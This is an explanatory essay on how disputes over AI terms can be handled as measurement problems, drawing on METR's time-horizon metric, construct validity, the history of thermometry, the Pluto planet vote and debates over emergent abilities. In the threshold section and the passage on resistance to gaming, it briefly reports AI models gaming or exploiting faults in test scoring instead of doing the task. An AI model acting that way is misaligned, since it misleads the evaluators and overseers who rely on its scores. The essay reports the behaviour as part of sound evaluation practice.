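# Treating disputes over AI definitions as measurement problems

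## What it means to treat a definition as a measurement problem

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about words. They can have the same test results and still dispute whether a system reasons, has general intelligence or has become dangerous. One way to handle such a dispute is to treat each side's definition as a measuring procedure. The parties write down what each definition measures, under what conditions and with what cut-off, and then ask which procedure suits their purpose. Most of the tools come from psychologists, who have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, and from philosophers' attempts to tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about language.

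Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, are looking at the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026. Ana says the model can do a programming task that takes a skilled person four hours, and Ben says it can't, though neither doubts the results.

### Two readings of one curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the results as a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a January 2026 clarification, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at that success rate. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone, but the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

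To get the number, METR first pays professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no usable timing. The model then attempts each task several times through a *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and decides what it can see, store and do. Each attempt passes or fails. Finally METR fits a curve to the model's results:

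p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 in March. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes before METR's analysis corrected for noisy task lengths, which raised it by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% horizon and the uncorrected 80% horizon determine the whole curve. β is near 0.6, and the predicted success rate on a four-hour task is about 66%.

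Ana counts a task as within a model's ability if the model succeeds more often than not. Ben wants at least 80% success, and would not say that a colleague "can do" a task they fail one time in three. Both have read the curve correctly, and neither answer depends on the particular fit. METR tried other curves, left out the public tasks and allowed for errors in the human times, and the lowest 50% horizon it tabulated for this model was still above five hours. The alternative curves at most doubled the 80% horizon, which was still well short of four hours.

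"Succeeds two times in three" is ambiguous. A model might solve every four-hour task on two attempts out of three, or it might always solve two-thirds of the tasks and never the others. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mixture for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who plans to rerun failed jobs, because a second attempt is wasted on a task that the model always fails.

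### From a word to a number

Ana and Ben are arguing over what psychologists call a *construct*, a property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Reasoning, general intelligence and the ability to do long tasks are all constructs. To study one, a researcher needs an *operationalisation*, a procedure that uses tasks, conditions and a scoring rule to turn the construct into something observable. Usually several are available. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes measurement as a function that reduces a world with very many features to a few interpretable numbers. Different functions for the same concept keep different features, so they may support different conclusions.

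Wallach and colleagues (2025) divide the process of measuring a concept into four levels, which Branford and Kraft (2026) summarise in *The Benchmark Trap*. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings that people give a term for their various purposes. The *systematised concept* is one clear definition chosen from that range for a stated purpose. The *measurement instrument* is the test that researchers build to fit the definition, and the *measurements* are the resulting scores. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. One test is unlikely to serve both a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model with human thinking.

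In METR's case, the background concept is whatever people mean by "can do long tasks". A manager is thinking of work to hand over, while a safety researcher is thinking of what a model might get done without supervision. The systematised concept is the time humans take on well-specified software tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The instrument consists of about 230 tasks with their human timings, the harness, the pass/fail scoring and the fitted curve. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes is a measurement. Ana and Ben use the same instrument but different systematised concepts, because each specifies a different success rate.

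Many AI tests don't define the concept they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. By Branford and Kraft's account, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended concept. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That seems stronger than the count supports, since an unvalidated test may still be good. A contested definition is also a smaller fault than a missing one, because readers can at least see it and reject it. Without a definition, each reader supplies their own, and two people can cite the same score for opposite claims.

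An operationalisation can lack reliability or construct validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. It is a property of the test, while a model's own consistency is its success rate. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A typing test could give the same score every time and still be a poor test of programming.

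The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of construct validity in 1955. Nobody can check a measure of intelligence against intelligence itself, so researchers have to validate it indirectly, using what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of expectations, drawn from theory, about how the construct relates to other things. In Dell and Rambachan's summary, the theory implies what a measure should correlate with, what it should stay distinct from and how stable it should be across settings. No single check can show that a measure is valid, but each one rules out some candidates.

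METR's horizon has a mixed record on such checks. It should agree with similar measures elsewhere, and it partly does, since METR found similar exponential growth when it computed horizons in other domains. It should also measure more than familiarity with the test. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of that fall to a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, so METR suspects that the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The horizon does worst on stability across settings. Its level differs greatly between domains, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over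 several orders of magnitude.

Another weakness is the unit, human time, which is a *proxy* that METR measures in place of difficulty because it is easier to observe. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model therefore moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

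Time horizon estimates are more reliable for the trend than for any one model, so it is much safer to claim that horizons are doubling quickly than that a particular model has passed eight hours. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new test software, and the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the central figure literally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a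 systematic error as large as the differences between people.

By spring 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. None of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and from May METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 METR published an update, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continues on checkable work. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6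 months. Faisal doesn't say what success rate the working-week figure assumes, and for Opus 4.6 the measured task length differed tenfold between success rates of 50% and 80%. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

The open-ended tasks rely more on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Someone who says AI can now do a week's work and someone who says it still can't do a researcher's job may both be relying on this same update.

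### Dropping the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people disagree about anything besides a word. A dispute is verbal, roughly, when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. In the test, the parties stop using the contested term and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree on, and whose truth was part of what they were arguing about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about substance; otherwise, it was probably verbal. Chalmers allows that a few concepts may be so basic that no vocabulary remains for restating the disagreement, in which case failing to find such a sentence shows little.

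Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, had described a more informal version in the essay *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. In Yudkowsky's example, two people disagree about whether a tree that falls in a forest with nobody there makes a sound. When they can't use "sound" or its synonyms, the one who said yes says that the tree sends pressure waves through the air, and the one who said no says that nobody has an experience of hearing. Each accepts the other's statement, so they have nothing left to argue about.

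Ana and Ben can treat "can do" the same way. Both accept that METR's curve predicts success on about 66% of attempts at four-hour tasks like those in its test, so if they were arguing only about that rate, their dispute is settled.

They may still disagree about a fact. Suppose Ana expects the 66% to hold for their own company's code and Ben doesn't. Ben has some reason for doubt, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing system. They can settle the question by running the model on a sample of their own jobs.

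Or they may disagree about what to do. A model that succeeds two times in three saves a lot of labour if Ana's automatic checks catch every failure within minutes, but it is a liability if Ben's code goes straight to customers. In this case, the success rate each demands depends on the consequences of a failure, and discussing those would help them more than discussing the meaning of "can".

A public argument from November 2026 can also be separated into a disagreement over a word and a factual question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for the work their models do there. Naam extrapolated the estimates from METR's results using a general index of AI capability. At 80% success, they were 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the in-house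 horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Apart from the word "wrong", METR and Naam agree on a good deal, since METR describes its tasks on its own page as much cleaner than real jobs. The remaining question, which is factual and has large consequences, is whether growth on checkable tasks predicts growth on messy ones. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This is the right kind of evidence, but a few months of data from one company only weakly supports a claim about the trend.

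Naam also states that none of this is meant to blame the forecasters, and calls the people at METR honest and competent. Many arguments about AI instead use a moral framing, in which each side treats the other's definition as evidence of bad faith. One side says that anyone who asks for 80% is in denial or has moved the goalposts, and the other says that anyone content with 50% must be selling something. The choice of definition is weak evidence of bad faith, because Ana and Ben would choose as they did if both were perfectly honest and had different jobs to do. Better evidence would be a cut-off changed after someone saw the result, or concealed test conditions.

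A motive is a good reason to check a score more closely, but it doesn't show what the score measures. Branford and Kraft argue for scepticism towards claims of human-like reasoning because the companies that promote such claims profit from them. Yet Branford and Kraft trace most of the harm to ordinary practices that each participant could defend, and warn against blaming a few "bad apples". Naam's essay keeps conduct and measurement reasonably separate. It calls Anthropic irresponsible for withholding data, but makes that complaint separately, and no choice of horizon would answer it because it concerns conduct.

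### The parts of a testable threshold

Many disputes about AI are over a *threshold definition*, which says that a term applies once a measured quantity reaches a stated cut-off. "Can do four-hour tasks" becomes one when someone states the cut-off. Two opponents can look up the answer only if the definition specifies six things.

| Part | What it fixes | One version of the four-hour claim |
|---|---|---|
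| Quantity | What the number counts | Predicted success rate on software tasks that take a person four hours |
| Baseline or reference group | Whose performance sets the unit | Paid professionals with about five years' experience, new to the project |
| Test conditions | Everything apart from the model that affects the score | A named harness, fixed token and time limits, six attempts per task |
| Cut-off | How much is enough | 80% |
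| Rule for uncertainty | What to do when the error bars straddle the cut-off | The lower end of the 95% interval must clear it |
| Adjudicator and date | Whose finding counts, and as of when | METR, on the figures it has published by December 31, 2026 |

Choices other than the cut-off get less attention, but any of them can reverse the verdict. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a "four-hour task" may take much less time for someone who already knows the code. METR also averages only the testers' successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed ones raises time horizons by 28 to 47%.

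The test conditions include a policy on cheating. After each evaluation, METR looks for runs where the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide which of those runs to rescore. A tester who skipped this step could report a longer horizon for the same model.

The rule for uncertainty is easy to forget, but it sometimes decides whether a model meets the definition. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Ana and Ben's model, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It passes a four-hour bar at 50% success if the rule uses the central estimate, but fails if the lower end of the interval has to clear the bar. Opus 4.6 passes either way because its interval starts at 5.3 hours.

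Some cut-offs require a number that nobody has. A person might insist that "can do" means 99% success, which is a sensible demand for a payment system, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who sets that bar needs a new test or has to accept that the question stays open for now.

The date matters because measurements change after publication. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the models and their test runs had not changed. If two people had bet on whether a model's horizon exceeded a threshold close to its measured value, one could have won by METR's February figure and the other by its March figure.

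A definition can have all six parts and still measure the wrong thing. Choosing between rival measures requires separate criteria. For some words, which philosophers call essentially contested concepts, the argument over the right use may never end.

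## Two precedents from science: temperature and the planets

Physicists had to choose between rival measures of temperature when nobody knew the true value of any temperature, and they gradually found evidence that favoured one choice. Astronomers later voted to choose between rival definitions of "planet", although they already knew the orbits of the objects in question.

### Thermometers that disagreed

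Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, traces the first case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer needs fixed points, temperatures that anyone can reproduce, and even these were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society in London set up a committee on the problem, because the boiling points of water marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. As Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at a stated pressure proved a more reliable standard than the water itself.

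The fixed points settled only two readings on a thermometer. Makers marked 0 at melting ice and 100 at steam, then divided the gap into equal degrees, which assumed that the liquid expanded evenly. New York University lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison of three liquids. When the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer 26, though all three agreed at 0 and 100.

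Testing which thermometer was right was circular, a difficulty Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). Nobody can observe temperature directly, so an experimenter infers it from something visible, such as the height h of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law, T = f(h). Checking that law requires values of both h and T, but only a thermometer already known to be right could supply T.

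De Luc tried to test thermometers without already trusting one, by mixing water at known temperatures. Equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points should end up halfway between, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. In a mixture that should have been at 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so mercury came closest. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and checking that would have required a trustworthy thermometer. The chemist John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had settled whether the assumption was true.

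### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, as they must if that type gives true temperatures. Applying this requirement, called *comparability*, takes no theory of heat, just the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time.

Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of enclosed air. Readings are in °C, and blanks mark temperatures with no figure in the notes.

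| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air reads 100 | Air reads 200 | Air reads 250 | Air reads 300 | Air reads 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 100.00 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 100.00 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 100.00 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | 100.00 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

At 350 degrees, two properly made mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees, so "the temperature by a mercury thermometer" had no single value unless the kind of glass was specified. Someone who had only an ordinary-glass thermometer and checked it against an air thermometer at 250 degrees would have noticed nothing wrong.

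Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at 0°C and another at 583, about a quarter less. They read 155.99 and 155.82 in one trial, 212.25 and 212.27 in another, and 339.68 and 339.39 in the hottest, where the gap was largest, at 0.29 degrees. From then on, Regnault used only air thermometers above 100°C.

Comparability can rule out a type of instrument, but it can't show that the remaining type is accurate. Identical clocks that all run slow would pass because they agree with each other. A thermometer containing sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide) matched the air thermometer near 100 degrees but read three degrees lower at about 320. If thermometers of that type had also agreed with each other, Regnault could not have used his test to choose between the two gases. He also did not show that air expands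 evenly, as NYU's notes on a later chapter point out, and his tests stopped at about 340°C.

### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted the air thermometer as a practical standard but thought a definition of temperature should not depend on the behaviour of a particular substance. For this reason, he called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848). The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat passing between two bodies depends only on their temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree yields the same work anywhere on the scale.

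By 1854 Thomson had replaced this with a definition that stayed much closer to the air scale:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from an ideal one, and calculated corrections from the results. A later paper, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale. A definition that refers to no substance therefore supported the use of the air thermometer, which Regnault had chosen for its consistency.

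Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start with a standard they know may be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the second to correct the first. People trusted the earliest heat-indicating devices because the readings roughly matched the sense of touch, but later they trusted the devices over touch where the two conflicted. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter but feel colder in summer. In NYU's notes, Chang compares epistemic iteration to a pair of scratched glasses that still let the wearer see the scratches.

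Chang denies that such progress can mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can check the truth independently. Isaac disagrees, arguing that when methods based on different theories give the same number, that number reflects something stable in the world. Physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, both from the jittering of tiny particles in fluid and from the charge of the electron. The values agreed, even though the jittering was the evidence in one method and a source of noise in the other. Someone choosing between measures needn't settle this argument, since Chang and Isaac would both want to see the methods agree.

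### Five criteria for choosing a measure

The first criterion, Regnault's test, is *agreement among instruments of one kind*. For AI, it means rerunning a benchmark with a different harness or a fresh sample of similar tasks and seeing whether the score holds. METR's recalculation without its public tasks was one such check.

*Agreement with independent measures* also comes from thermometry. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet checked a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current, against an air thermometer and then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had earlier made a temperature scale for kilns based on how much clay shrinks. It put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. Other methods gave widely varying figures, from 1,000 to 2,233°F, but all were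 less than half of Wedgwood's. The modern value is about 1,763°F. Chang notes that each rival method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was agreement with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, psychologists later made similar checks part of testing construct validity. The measures have to be independent, because two benchmarks that reuse the same leaked problems will agree because of the leak.

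Chang takes *predictive power* from general philosophy of science, where Carl Hempel listed the prediction of previously unknown phenomena among the marks of a good theory. Thermometry also illustrates it, because a reading on Thomson's scale implies how much work an engine could do. An AI score has predictive power if it forecasts something outside the test, such as how well a model will do on a company's own code.

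*Fit to purpose* comes mainly from later work on measurement in the social sciences. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects for a single number to capture, so the right measures depend on people's goals and values. A serious objection comes from *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, which argues that seismologists succeeded in quantifying earthquake size precisely because they kept stakeholders' values out of designing and testing the measure. The two views conflict less if the purpose determines which property to measure but doesn't influence the readings. For example, Ben can set an 80% cut-off to suit his customers, but his choice doesn't affect which runs METR counts as passes.

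The last criterion, *resistance to gaming*, comes from economics and social statistics. Thermometry didn't need it, because mercury doesn't change its behavior to get a better reading. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. AI developers can train a model on material that resembles a test, and a model can exploit faults in the scoring.

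These criteria can conflict. Secret tasks are harder to game, but outsiders can't rerun them to see whether they get the same results. There is no formula for weighing the two, though a buyer comparing competing products has more reason to worry about gaming than a laboratory testing its own model in private.

### A vote on the planets

In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body far beyond Pluto. It is slightly smaller in diameter than Pluto but about 25% more massive, according to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026). If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to say why Eris wasn't. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, gave the problem to a working group. Perek (2006) reports in *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition* that the group agreed on the science but not on social and cultural issues, including the status of Pluto. The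 IAU then formed a broader committee that included a historian and a popular science writer, and asked it to balance scientific facts with social acceptance.

On August 24, 2006, IAU members meeting in Prague adopted three conditions for being a planet in the Solar System (IAU, 2006). A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with a belt of other icy bodies. The resolution classifies it as a "dwarf planet", a category separate from planets.

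More than 2,500 astronomers attended the assembly, but only about 400 were present for the vote. The definition passed by a large majority, though nobody counted the votes. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, says that 411 people voted on it. The IAU counted the same number of votes on a separate resolution about Pluto's class, which passed with 237 in favour, 157 against and 17 abstentions.

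Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against the definition. Alan Stern, a leading critic, would call anything a planet if it is massive enough for gravity to make it round but not enough for nuclear fusion. He objects that the IAU's third condition makes planethood depend on location. In the outer Solar System, Earth would have a much larger orbit to clear and would no longer qualify. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) adds that geologists already use the word in something like Stern's sense. If the IAU's definition were applied consistently, the crust of Jupiter's moon Europa would be "non-planetary".

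Stern's definition gives the Solar System more than 100 planets, including the Moon. Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet*, treats that as a reason to reject the definition. Brown, who led the team that found Eris, argues that anyone who denies that the Moon is a planet already accepts that orbits matter. This is a good argument against people who want only Pluto reinstated, but it is weaker against Stern, who welcomes the extra planets.

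Better observations could not settle whether Pluto is a planet. *Geophysical Classification of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Moons* (2013) proposes codes for the mass, composition and orbital class of every round body smaller than a star, and each body gets the same codes under any definition of "planet". By Chalmers's test, the dispute over Pluto is therefore largely verbal. The remaining disagreement is over which grouping is more useful, and the answer may be different for a geologist comparing surfaces than for someone studying how large bodies shape the orbits around them.

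The IAU's wording is also incomplete as a threshold definition, because it gives no cut-off for "cleared". Ravi Kumar Kopparapu, a planetary scientist at NASA, points out that asteroids share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter. The missing cut-off causes little trouble in practice, since the eight planets dominate their surroundings far more than Pluto does.

### What carries over to AI

The physicist Ernst Mach held in 1896 that no fact determines which thermometer fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard. On this view, Regnault's choice of air resembles the IAU's vote on what counts as a planet. But later experiments could have counted against air, and Joule and Thomson's supported it. No discovery about Pluto's orbit could show in the same sense that the vote was wrong, although the IAU's classification might prove unhelpful. It therefore helps to ask each side in a dispute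 over an AI definition what result would make it change its measure.

Thermometry suggests that people with rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't have to wait for a theory of intelligence. They can start with imperfect tests, compare them and discard the ones that fail. They should also check the range over which each test is reliable. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F on a thermometer whose mercury had frozen, which happens at about −40°F. Benchmarks have limits too, and METR has called its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

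The history of thermometry doesn't guarantee that AI tests will converge. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, as Regnault had assumed in his test, but "reasoning" may cover several abilities that don't always occur together. In that case, two sound tests could permanently give different results. Physicists also had decades to compare instruments, whereas a new AI model may replace the old one before anyone finishes cross-checking the tests.

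The planet vote shows that an institution can define a word for its own purposes when the facts are agreed, and that people with other purposes can ignore the definition. Pearson cites a 2018 paper which found that planetary scientists still weren't using the IAU's definition. In AI, the facts are often less settled than Pluto's orbit was, because scores change with test conditions and companies keep some results private. When the facts are unsettled, it is premature to call a dispute semantic. Pluto's demotion also cost nobody any money, whereas a finding that an AI system meets a definition can change what a company owes its partners or which safeguards it must adopt.

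## Sudden gains and sudden failures that depend on the scoring rule

Two disputes about language models began with sudden changes in test scores. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and some models that could solve a small puzzle seemed to fail suddenly as the puzzle grew. Much of both arguments was about scoring, because the tests gave credit only when every part of a long answer was right.

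Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under *exact match*, a scoring rule that gives one point for a perfect answer and zero otherwise, the model's expected score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of five | Exact-match score |
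|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the number of correct tokens less than doubles, but the exact-match score rises nineteenfold. The rise is sharper for longer answers. With 50 tokens, the exact-match score is about 0.5% when p is 0.9 and 36% when p is 0.98.

### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even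 the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

If abilities really arrive this way, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the researcher's choice of score could produce the jump. They assumed that a model's error in predicting each token shrinks smoothly as the model grows:

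p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

N is the number of parameters, L is the length of the answer, and c and α are constants, with α negative. The exact-match score rises sharply as N increases, while the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. A model's score on a question therefore jumps from zero to one when its probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26% and its probability for the most likely wrong option falls from 26% to 24%.

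Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact-match accuracy jumped when the answers had four or five digits. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the models improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions, since 100 are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. On the larger test, every model beat chance even by exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

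"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. Exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-made list. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two rules. In a more direct test, LaMDA's apparent jumps on some tasks disappeared when those tasks were rescored with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

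Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly when scored by average error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when scored by how many images they rebuilt within a fixed error. Other networks seemed to gain the ability to classify handwritten characters suddenly when they had to get several in a row right to earn a point. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

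### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2022, when they warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where errors can't compound over a long answer. The multiple-choice argument applies to some of those cases.

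*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents results that are harder to explain by the scoring rule. It plots performance against *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than model size. The tests were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. The curves for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score all bent at about the same loss. The last two measures are continuous, so a pass/fail rule can't have produced the bend in their curves.

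The Brier score improved before that point, but it was no better than random guessing. A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, so early progress on this measure needn't mean the model has begun to learn the subject. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review, concludes that a smooth metric doesn't settle the question, because its interpretation depends on the baseline for mastering the task.

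The 2024 paper also redefines an emergent ability as one absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. This makes emergence somewhat easier to predict. Once developers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can estimate when a new model will reach it, but they still can't find that threshold for an ability no model has yet shown.

Another account is more about the cause of the abilities than the shape of the curve. According to the review, Lu and colleagues attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, but adds that researchers dispute whether they do.

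The better scoring rule depends on how the score will be used. An accountant has no use for a sum with four of its five digits right, so exact match is the appropriate score there, and the jump in usefulness is real. Someone forecasting what next year's model will do should prefer partial credit, because it shows progress earlier.

### A puzzle that doubles with every disk

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

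*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Apple team gave OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of DeepSeek-R1 usually 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move in the final answer, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. As the puzzles got larger, accuracy on all four fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

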